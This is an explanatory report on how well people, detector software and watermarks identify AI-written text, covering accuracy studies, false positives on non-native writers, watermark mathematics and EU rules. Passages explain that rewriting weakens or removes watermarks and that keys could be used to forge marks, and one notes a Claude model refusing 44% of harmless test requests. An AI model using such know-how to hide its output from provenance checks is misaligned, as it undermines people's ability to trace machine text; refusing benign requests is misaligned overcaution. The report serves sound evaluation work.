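Text length and reader effort probably also affect how well people recognise AI text. The Airbnb profiles were 30 to 60 words long and the freelance profiles 60 to 90. In the dating and freelance experiments, readers typically spent about 14 seconds on each profile. The articles in Russell's study averaged 600 to 800 words, and the freelancers who judged them completed only 8 to 12 an hour.

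Genre can affect even specialists' accuracy. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 people who researched or worked with LLMs, in nine languages. Their accuracy averaged 87.6%, with 100% on Russian news and about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. The tweets contained few clues, and models have been trained on a lot of Wikipedia text. Most of the tests also showed a human text and a machine text together, which is easier than judging a single text, as a teacher must.

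Using chatbots often is not enough to make someone good at recognising AI text. One of Russell's non-experts used them daily, though not for writing. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. How often people used AI did not predict their accuracy, but feedback improved it. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest. People who edit AI drafts for a living get similar feedback, because they know where the drafts came from. Feedback may not have helped in Jakesch's experiment because the profiles were short and the models imitated real ones, which left readers little to learn.

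Voting helped Russell's experts because they looked for different things and tended to make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, three of the five would wrongly flag only about one human article in 900. Voting helps weak readers much less. If each of five people flagged 36% of human texts, a majority vote would still flag 25% if their errors were independent, and more if they shared misconceptions.

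### The wider picture and newer models

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices published in 2025 and 2026. Of 24 estimates of accuracy on text, only two were clearly above 50%. Trainee teachers scored 49.9% on school essays. In another study, 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German theses. They correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and mistook 36% of the human ones for AI.

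The count of two understates how well readers did, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. One study of personal statements therefore doesn't count as clearly above chance, although its two readers were 97% and 99% accurate. Accuracy averaged 58% across the studies of application statements, essays and academic manuscripts. Ramos also searched a single database and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results. Russell's study is not among the 30, and averages would in any case not reveal a few unusually skilled people.

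Earlier evidence on teachers is similar. According to the survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), teachers of English as a second language recognised AI essays with 61% accuracy, which rose to 67% after a little exposure and self-training.

There is less evidence about current models. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude from 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people that readers cannot recognise AI news. But the newest model they used was GPT-4o, and about 98% of the texts were by machines, so only about 46 judgments can have concerned human writing. Their figures also conflict, since 1,054 people making at least five judgments each would have made more than 5,000. The newest model in Russell's study, o1-pro, dates from 2024. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that software can still recognise text by recent models,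 but that doesn't show that people can.

AI-assisted writing is even harder to test, because neither "human" nor "AI" describes it. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), all the writers had access to a chatbot, but only some were warned about detection. When judges had to pick the human text from pairs, they chose the warned writers' texts slightly more often.

### What the expert result means for a lone teacher

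Russell's result shows that some people can recognise AI articles, and that a panel of them can be extremely accurate. It would support using such a panel on long articles written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. Even for these articles, the panel's true false-positive rate could be as high as about 2%, although it wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles.

A teacher usually works alone. Suppose she has 1,000 essays to mark, 100 of them AI-written, and that readers make mistakes on essays as often as they did in the experiments:

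| Reader | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 5 | 93 | 12 | 89% |
| Average of the five experts | 87 | 50 | 63% |
| Expert 2 | 88 | 108 | 45% |
| Lecturers judging German theses | 57 | 324 | 15% |
| Russell's non-experts | 57 | 465 | 11% |

Even a teacher as good as the average expert would wrongly accuse 50 students. The real figure could be higher, because the experts judged edited articles by professional journalists, not formal essays by students writing in a second language. They also had clues that an essay may lack, since the models were prompted to include quotations from experts and made them up.

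She also can't know which row describes her. Russell and colleagues used a test to identify their experts, and six of the ten experienced candidates failed. Suppose a teacher who often uses ChatGPT for writing has a 40% chance of being as good as the average expert and otherwise judges like a non-expert. Only about 19% of her accusations would be correct. That may be too pessimistic, since the candidates who failed were probably better than the non-experts, but frequent use of ChatGPT clearly doesn't qualify someone to accuse students.

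A teacher may not learn from classroom experience how well she recognises AI essays. If a student she suspects confesses, she learns that she was right, but if he denies it, she may conclude that he is lying. She also never hears about the AI essays she missed. She could test herself on a mixture of chatbot essays and student essays from before ChatGPT, with the authors hidden. But to be 95% sure that she wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human essays, she would have to judge about 300 human essays without flagging any.

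### Confidence and accuracy

Readers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Clark's readers chose "definitely" for about half their answers with both GPT-2 and GPT-3, although their accuracy fell from 58% with GPT-2 to 50% with GPT-3. Russell's non-experts rated their confidence at 4.03 on a five-point scale, only slightly below the experts' 4.39 for the same batch, even though the non-experts were guessing and the experts were nearly always right. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier study in which both new and experienced teachers were overconfident about spotting AI essays.

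In Milička's experiment, people without feedback did worst when they were most certain. At the highest of seven confidence levels, they were wrong more often than right. Those who received feedback did much better at that level, although the overall link between their confidence and accuracy was too weak to rule out chance.

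## Detection software and the writers it misjudges

Teachers who doubt their own judgment can paste an essay into a detector and get a percentage within seconds. The best detectors now make far fewer mistakes than most readers, but some tools anyone can try online flag nearly everything.

### How detectors work

One design measures how predictable a text is. The detector feeds the text to a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity:

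perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of word i. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and at 1 in 100 it is 100. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that compared three detectors in 2026, reports that GPTZero uses both perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies through a text.

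People write predictable prose too. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on more than 100,000 documents that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT was released. Four detectors that used simple predictability statistics flagged at least 99.8% of the documents. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, flagged almost none. However, Park and colleagues used the same cut-off score for every detector, and better cut-offs might have improved the results of some of the worst ones.

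The other design is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. Developers collect texts by people and by models, and the program adjusts itself until it can tell them apart. The two sets should match in subject and length. If all the human texts were restaurant reviews and all the AI texts were essays, the program might learn only to recognise restaurant reviews. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers. Pangram's developers also use "hard-negative mining", in which they search for human texts that the program mistakes for AI and train it on those.

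Either kind of detector uses far more of the text than a reader who looks for dashes. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch says that "delve", frequent em dashes and lists of three can all contribute to a flag, but that detectors weigh patterns across the whole piece. Forensic linguists also rely on combinations. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) gives the example of the Unabomber's manifesto, which investigators connected to Ted Kaczynski's other writings through twelve expressions, including "clearly" and "at any rate", that are common individually but that few people use all together.

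A classifier can also learn which features usually occur together, so it doesn't have to count formal vocabulary, dashes and triads as three separate pieces of evidence when they all come from one formal style. But no one can check why it flagged a text, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied source.

### What "98% AI" may mean

A teacher who sees "98% AI" will probably take it as a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay. Schnell points out that the number might instead be the share of sentences that resemble AI writing, a ranking against some reference collection, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. A real probability would depend on what share of her students use AI, which the detector's maker doesn't know.

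GPTZero estimates the probabilities that a text is human, AI or mixed, while Turnitin, which many universities use, reports the percentage of the text that it attributes to AI and replaces low scores with an asterisk. In 2024, the journal *L'Esprit d'Archimède* published an article that credited many of its passages to ChatGPT. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram classified the article as 93% human, and that some of the ChatGPT passages were in segments it labelled human with high confidence. In other trials, unaltered sentences changed category when the text around them changed. A highlighted sentence is therefore only weak evidence that AI wrote that sentence.

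The text a teacher pastes into a detector can also affect the verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that removing headings and essay questions that applicants had left in their files changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else.

A detector can be wrong even when its score is very high. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. GPTZero scored 0.71% of them, about 14 passages, above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored the same percentage above 0.9, so nearly all of its mistakes came with scores that would have looked conclusive.

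### The limit on any detector

No detector can be perfect if people and models sometimes write the same text. Schnell explains why by imagining an ideal detector that knows, for every possible text x, the probability that a person would write it, P_H(x), and the probability that a model would, P_A(x). Its best strategy is to choose whichever is larger. How often it succeeds depends on the total variation distance (TV), which measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

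TV = ½ × Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

The distance is 0 if people and models produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. When half of all texts are AI-written:

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) ÷ 2

As an example, suppose that a detector can distinguish only three kinds of essay:

| Kind of essay | Share of human essays | Share of AI essays | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 30% | Human |
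| Ordinary | 30% | 30% | Either |
| Polished | 20% | 40% | AI |

The gaps are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, and half their sum is 20 points, so the distance is 0.2. The formula gives a maximum accuracy of 60%. If the detector guesses "human" for ordinary essays, it correctly labels 80% of the human essays and 40% of the AI ones, which averages 60%. No software could do better without more information about the essays.

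A reader who checks only whether a 500-word essay contains an em dash can also achieve an accuracy of at most 60%. By the earlier estimates, 99.5% of GPT-4.1's essays and 80.1% of human ones contain a dash, so the distance is 0.19. Counting the dashes raises the distance to 0.69 and the best possible accuracy to 85%, assuming that every human writer uses dashes at the average human rate. A detector that also uses vocabulary and sentence structure can do better.

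The formula does not show that detection must fail. If a detector is right 99% of the time on equal numbers of human and AI texts, the formula implies that the distance between the two kinds of text is at least 0.98. But that result would apply only to the texts tested. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, because a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently. Models and prompts vary too, so a detector may separate one pair of sources almost perfectly and do badly on another.

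### Why longer texts are easier

Small differences add up over a long text. Suppose a detector can guess correctly from one sentence 60% of the time, and each sentence provides independent evidence. A majority vote across the sentences would be right 85% of the time with 25 sentences and 98% with 101.

A writer's habits persist from one sentence to the next, so extra text usually improves detection less than it would if the sentences were independent. Schnell notes that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

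Detectors make more mistakes on short texts. GPTZero and Pangram each flagged about 2% to 3% of the human-written reviews under 50 words in Jabarian and Imas's collection. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages of that length. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR that mistakes are more likely when there is little writing to evaluate.

### The 2023 study of non-native writers

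The best-known evidence against detectors comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

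Liang and colleagues suspected that second-language writers use a narrower range of words, which makes their prose more predictable. The 18 TOEFL essays that every detector flagged did have lower perplexity, meaning they were more predictable, than the rest. When ChatGPT gave the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, the average false-positive rate fell to about 12%. When it simplified the vocabulary in the eighth-graders' essays, the rate for those essays rose to 57%.

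The two groups differed in more than language. One set of essays came from a Chinese forum for people preparing for the test, and the other from American schoolchildren with different assignments. The vocabulary experiment is better evidence, since it compares each essay with a revised version of the same essay. But most of the seven detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and Liang and colleagues warned that newer detectors might behave differently.

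### Current false-positive rates

Several researchers have since tested commercial detectors on text written before ChatGPT, so any flag is a mistake. Jabarian and Imas used reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés. Epoch AI used passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 texts from a public collection of news, abstracts, Reddit posts and Wikipedia pages. The admissions study used application essays for an American master's programme and counted an applicant as flagged if any of their essays was.

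| Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 passages (Jabarian and Imas) | 0% | 0.71% | 0.11% |
| 495 passages (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| 200 texts (*Synthetic Sources?*) | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Applicants with several essays each (*AI-written admissions essays*) | 0.3% | 0.8% | not tested |

The first row uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Jabarian and Imas also report results with cut-offs tuned to the same texts they tested, which makes every detector look more accurate. At 0.5, the fourth detector they tested, an older open-source classifier, flagged 95% of the human passages.

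The admissions essays may be the best guide to how detectors treat students' work. The material in the other three collections was already public, so the companies may have trained their classifiers on some of it as examples of human writing, but they are unlikely to have seen private application essays.

In June 2026 the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* published a comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers, 40 of each kind. The human papers were graduate theses from before ChatGPT. This table gives the average percentage of each paper that the detectors attributed to AI:

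| Papers | True AI share | Turnitin | GPTZero | Copyleaks | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Part human, part AI | 46.3% | 33.9% | 21.9% | 23.2% | 45.5% |
| The same, with the AI parts disguised | 44.8% | 35.3% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 43.6% |
| Entirely AI | 100% | 0% | 14.3% | 14.0% | 85.7% |

None of the detectors attributed more than a small part of any human thesis to AI. But with only 40 theses, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a teacher with 900 human-written essays would get about 63 false flags.

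Turnitin's record on the human theses is much less impressive beside its record on the AI papers, because a detector that never flagged anything would also make no false positives. Turnitin gave 21 of the 40 entirely AI-written papers a score of 0%. The other 19, which the averages leave out, received the asterisk it uses for scores under 20%, as did three of the human theses. The AI papers came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which produces long reports from web searches, so Turnitin might do better on ordinary chatbot essays.

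Pangram did best, and NPR reports that it was correct on 37 of the 40 mixed papers. The standard was loose, though, because any score between 32.1% and 63.1%, the lowest and highest AI shares in the group, counted as correct. Pangram could have given a score of 60% to a paper that was one third AI and still been marked correct.

### Which writers detectors misjudge

The evidence on particular groups of writers comes from very different detectors:

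| Writers | Detector | Flagged | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native speakers taking the TOEFL | Average of seven from 2023 | 61.3% | About 5% of American eighth-graders |
| Non-native speakers using an editing service | 13 free detectors | 0% to 100% | None |
| Likely autistic Reddit users | OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 1.7% | 1.2% of other Reddit users |
| Published fiction writers | Originality.ai | 9.7% | 0.9% of bloggers and scientists |

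The admissions study found no evidence that GPTZero or Pangram misjudged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. If about half of the 7,462 applicants applied before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged about 30 of those earlier applicants and Pangram about 11. With so few mistakes, the researchers could have missed a modest difference between groups, but they are very unlikely to have missed one as large as Liang's.

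*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, seems to contradict this. Across six experiments, it reports median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers, which are close to Liang's figures. These rates describe the detectors used in those experiments, and someone deciding whether to trust a flag from Pangram or GPTZero today would do better to rely on tests of those products.

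*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than essays by native speakers, the reverse of Liang's result for English. Schnell also describes a study in which researchers built detectors specifically for essays on the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and found no bias against non-native writers.

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, investigated reports that people and software often mistake autistic writers for chatbots. They ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general ones. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter, which could have explained the gap, so the researchers cut about 33,000 longer posts to exactly 300 words.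 The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%.

That is five extra false flags per 1,000 posts, and the reason is unclear. Posts from the autism forums were slightly less predictable than the others, so Liang's explanation doesn't fit. Chambers and Kelley could not confirm who was autistic, and some of the newer posts may have been AI-written.

The choice of detector is a bigger problem. Chambers and Kelley used only the detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2. Park and colleagues ran the same detector, or a close relative, on their academic documents, and it flagged 93% of them. The similar classifier in Jabarian and Imas's test flagged 95% of human passages. Differences in genre or in how the researchers ran the software might explain why Chambers and Kelley's figure is below 2%. Their result is a reason to test current detectors on autistic people's writing, but it doesn't show how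 those detectors would perform.

### Why published prose may look machine-made

In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane put excerpts from her own 2019 book about AI into a detector, which reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. Callison-Burch's explanation is that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to the model, so a detector that relies on predictability may flag a published book that the model was trained on. This would especially affect famous passages, but not unpublished student essays.

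The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, gives another reason in *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (May 2026). Models learned from polished, edited prose, so experienced authors' writing has many of the patterns that detectors look for. The Guild argues that the more refined a writer's style is, the more it may resemble AI output.

Both explanations are plausible, but current detectors seem largely to have overcome these problems. Jabarian and Imas included 1,000 excerpts from old novels on Project Gutenberg, a free online library that is very likely in language models' training data. GPTZero flagged at most 14 of them and Pangram none. Neither detector flagged any of the passages by Epoch AI's established writers.

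Originality.ai's results fit the Guild's argument better. Of its 19 mistakes in Epoch AI's test, 16 were in published fiction. But each author contributed five passages, so those 16 could come from as few as four writers. A detector with a low average error rate may still misjudge a few people repeatedly.

### Text that a person wrote and a model edited

Most of these tests use text written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. Scores for AI-assisted writing are harder to interpret. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment in which detectors classified 97% to 100% of letters people had written for publication as human, but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them.

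Writers who ask different chatbots for the same help may also get very different detection scores. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, GPTZero gave human-written abstracts an average score of 55.5% after Gemini improved them and 19.8% after ChatGPT did.

Not all of these flags are false positives, because a model did change the text, but the reported percentage is a poor measure of how much help the author had. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a test of Turnitin on 81 essays. Turnitin flagged none of the entirely human ones, but the results suggest that it may overstate minor AI use and understate heavy use.

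Even human editing changes detector scores. Park and colleagues compared each document with its professionally edited version. Editing lowered the false-positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different sizes for these changes, but the same directions.

### The case for detectors and the Authors Guild's objections

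The strongest evidence for detectors is their performance on ordinary chatbot text. In June 2026 Epoch AI used simple prompts to generate 297 passages with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram detected all of them, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. All three detectors did worse when the models imitated a particular author, especially in scientific writing. That weakness lets some AI text through, but it doesn't make a flag less reliable as evidence against a human writer.

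Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and GPTZero makes mistakes at the rate Jabarian and Imas found. It would flag about 99 AI essays and 6 human ones, so 94% of its flags would be correct. Pangram would do better, with at most one or two false flags. For the average expert reader in Russell's experiment, the figure was 63%. If only 10 of the essays were AI-written, though, only 59% of GPTZero's flags would be correct. Detectors also did much better than the five admissions officers who rated 100 application essays. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would rate the AI one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time. GPTZero had supplied the labels for those essays, which may exaggerate the officers' mistakes, but not by enough to account for the difference.

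Even a low error rate produces many mistakes at a large institution. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* describes how Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector after considering its reported false-positive rate of about 1%. Vanderbilt had checked around 75,000 papers in a year, so that rate implied about 750 false flags if nearly all the papers were human-written. An individual student's risk also grows with the number of essays checked. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written essays and its mistakes are independent, a student who writes and submits 20 essays has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag.

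The Authors Guild tested five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram scored all ten at 0%, Originality.ai scored none above 1%, and Grammarly's highest score was 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, including 66% for an obituary of the novelist Joan Didion. Sidekicker.ai scored every article at 71% or more, and two at 100%.

The Guild concludes that most detectors are unreliable. It objects that the meaning of their percentages is unclear, that companies change the software constantly, and that detectors cannot distinguish a skilled human writer from a machine that imitates one. The last objection conflicts with its own results, since three of the five tools classified all ten articles as human. But ten articles are too few to establish that even these three reliably recognise human writing, because a detector with a false-positive rate of 25% would get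 all ten right about one time in 18. The Guild also did not test any AI-written text, so its results do not show whether the three tools would detect it.

Its objection about changing software is harder to answer. Jabarian and Imas, who are much more favourable to detectors, also expect their results to go out of date and recommend regular public audits. An editor who reads that a detector made no mistakes may be using a later version, on a kind of writing that nobody has tested it on.

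The Guild advises publishers to disclose how they use detectors and to give authors a full chance to defend themselves. It says that cancelling a contract because of a detector's score alone would be a material breach.

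## Watermarks as evidence of machine authorship

A watermark is a pattern that a model's operator deliberately puts into the model's choice of words and can later test for with a secret key, whereas detectors look for patterns that AI text happens to have. Readers can't see a watermark, and it doesn't depend on stylistic signs such as em dashes or the word "delve".

### Green and red words

A simple scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. LLMs write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and score every token in their vocabulary before choosing the next one. The watermark changes that choice in four steps:

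1. The software combines a secret key with the previous token to set a random-number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The same key and previous token always produce the same lists.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token as usual, and the process starts again with new lists.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues often used a bonus of 2. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, that bonus raises the green word's chance from 50% to 88%. The bonus makes little difference when only one word fits. After "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%, and even if "Obama" is red, the bonus for green words lowers that only to about 99.3%.

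To test a text, someone with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens, which doesn't require access to the model. The result is a z-score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number normally varies.

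If γ is 0.5, a text of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If 130 are green, z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.24. Only about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text would exceed about three times in 100,000. At that threshold they caught 98.4% of 200-token passages by a small model. Most of the passages they missed had predictable wording, and typically the model had reproduced human text from memory.

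These odds hold only if each token is a fresh trial. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a biography that repeats the name will score a green token every time. Counting each pair of tokens only once solves this. Apart from such repetition, a person's style should matter very little, because someone who doesn't know the key has no reason to favour green words, however formal their English. Goedecke argues that a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark by accident.

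### How SynthID-Text differs

The green bonus changes how likely the model is to use particular words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, in *Nature*) describes a mode of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text that avoids this. The model draws several candidate tokens according to its own probabilities, and the software compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The key and the preceding few tokens determine each candidate's score in each round. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random.

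In a sentence about the weather, "grey" and "overcast" might be equally likely. In a one-round tournament, both candidates are "grey" a quarter of the time, both are "overcast" a quarter of the time, and there is one of each half the time. If the key favours "grey" at this point, "grey" wins 75% of the time. Elsewhere the key will favour "overcast", so across many sentences the model still uses each word about equally often. Someone with the key can check whether the favoured words won more often than expected by chance. More rounds make the pattern easier to detect.

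Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text easier to detect than comparable watermarks. They also compared user ratings across about 20 million live responses from Gemini and found no significant loss of quality. Google has used the method in Gemini since 2024 and has open-sourced the software.

### Who marks text and who can check it

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it used one. In August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, reported that the company had debated the project for roughly two years and that the watermark had been ready for release for about a year. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reports that internal documents described it as 99.9% effective at detecting ChatGPT's output. That figure doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag a person's writing.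 The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that OpenAI held it back because extensive rewriting could defeat it and because it might unfairly affect groups such as non-native speakers.

OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026, in response to European law. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that textGrain would reach eligible ChatGPT users in the EU over the following weeks, and that business customers who build on OpenAI's models could switch it on anywhere. It is unclear whether the watermark is a version of the earlier tool.

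Anthropic watermarks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that use the watermark. Six of the older ones may not mark text reliably if a customer changes certain settings.

By early December 2026 the position was:

| Company | Text watermark | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|
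| Anthropic | 19 Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, including regulators, media and educational bodies |
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | Google's public detection site does not cover text |
| OpenAI | textGrain, announced for ChatGPT in the EU and optional for business customers | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

Google opened its detection site to everyone in October, but *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists only pictures, video and audio as content the site can check. A teacher therefore can't paste an essay into one public website and test it for all three companies' watermarks. A university might get access to Anthropic's test, but a student it accuses probably couldn't repeat the result.

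### What a positive and a negative result are worth

A watermark test can be much stronger evidence than style. With the error rates that Kirchenbauer and colleagues report, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 33,000. If AI wrote one essay in ten, a teacher would need a ratio of only 171 to be 95% sure that a flagged essay was AI-written. If Vanderbilt had tested its 75,000 papers this way, it could have expected about two false flags instead of 750.

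OpenAI's test is weaker, according to its published figures. Rijo reports that it caught about 95% of watermarked psychology passages of 400 tokens, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 psychology passages of that length included 60 by a model with OpenAI's watermark, 40 by models without it and 900 by people, the test would flag 57 of the watermarked passages and about 9 of the human ones, so 86% of its flags would be correct. A score far above the threshold would be much stronger evidence than one just above it, but OpenAI's tool reports only whether it found a watermark.

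The same test would miss 43 of the 100 AI essays, including all 40 by unmarked models. A negative result lowers the probability of AI authorship from 10% to just under 5%, and only because many of the AI essays carry the watermark. It is no evidence against the use of an unmarked model. Anthropic's key can't identify ChatGPT's text, and older text may come from a model that had no watermark at the time. An accused student therefore can't clear herself with a negative result, even if someone runs the test for her.

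### Short texts and predictable wording

Watermark tests, like detectors, work less well on short texts. In the 200-token example, 130 tokens (65%) were green. With the same share in a 40-token comment, z would be only 1.9, and about one in 35 unmarked comments of that length would score at least that high. OpenAI's detection rate fell from about 95% for 400-token passages to about 80% for 200-token ones.

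Subject matter has a similar effect. The token after "2 + 2 =" is nearly certain, so there is no real room for a watermark to change it. OpenAI found substantially lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology, and Anthropic expects a sparser watermark in factual passages and most computer code. Post-training may worsen the problem by making a model's next words more predictable, as Juzek and Ward's test of Llama 2 suggested.

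### Human text that a marked model has edited

A watermark records which words a model chose, so it can't show who had the ideas. Anthropic explains that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may make too few changes for the watermark to be detected. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Korean and has Claude translate it may therefore hand in an essay with as strong a watermark as one Claude invented for a classmate.

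The z-score can't separate these cases. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, about 80% of the tokens in marked text were green. The table applies that rate to a 200-token essay in which a person wrote the rest:

| Tokens the model chose | Expected green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 106 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 130 | 4.24 |
| 200 | 160 | 8.49 |

The middle row has the same score as the earlier example. That score could come from an essay half in the student's own words, or from one written entirely by a model on a subject with predictable wording. Anthropic accepts that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could produce watermarked press releases.

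Rewriting a marked text weakens the watermark, and enough rewriting removes it. The people a watermark test identifies may therefore be those who openly used a chatbot for help and saw no reason to disguise it.

### Forged marks and secret keys

A watermark could also incriminate the wrong person. Someone who learned enough about a company's key could write text that tested positive. A study for the European Commission (2026) includes how hard a mark is to forge among its criteria for judging these methods. Someone could also mislead people without forging anything, by putting another person's name on text from a chatbot that watermarks its output. But nobody can add a watermark to an article that its author has already published, because the watermark consists of the words themselves and an altered copy would no longer match the original.

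Keeping the key secret makes forgery harder, but it also means everyone else has to trust the company. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested from the outside whether Claude had a watermark. He asked models to write a phrase containing a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits. SynthID-Text's choices depend on the preceding tokens, so changing the digits should change which fruit a model using it picks most often.

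His first ten versions of the test found nothing in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a shift in Fable but none in two Claude models that were not yet watermarked. However, Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of about the same size. When Anthropic later added watermarks to the two comparison models, one of them developed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. His failed attempts show that outsiders can't conclude that a model has no watermark just because they fail to find one.

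### The law in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of text generators to mark the output in a machine-detectable form, as far as technically feasible. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that went on the market on or after that date, and older systems had until 2 December. The Act exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. It also exempts uses that the law authorises for investigating crime. A notice from Malta's data protection regulator describes the accompanying Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed, as voluntary.

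Since 2 August, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate text that informs the public on a matter of public interest has had a separate duty to disclose this when they publish it. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that the December deadline did not postpone this duty. The duty does not apply if someone takes editorial responsibility for the text and it has been either reviewed by a person or under editorial control. A newspaper may therefore publish an AI-assisted article without a label if an editor has properly checked it. The duty would not normally cover a novel or a student's coursework, although a publisher or university may have stricter rules.

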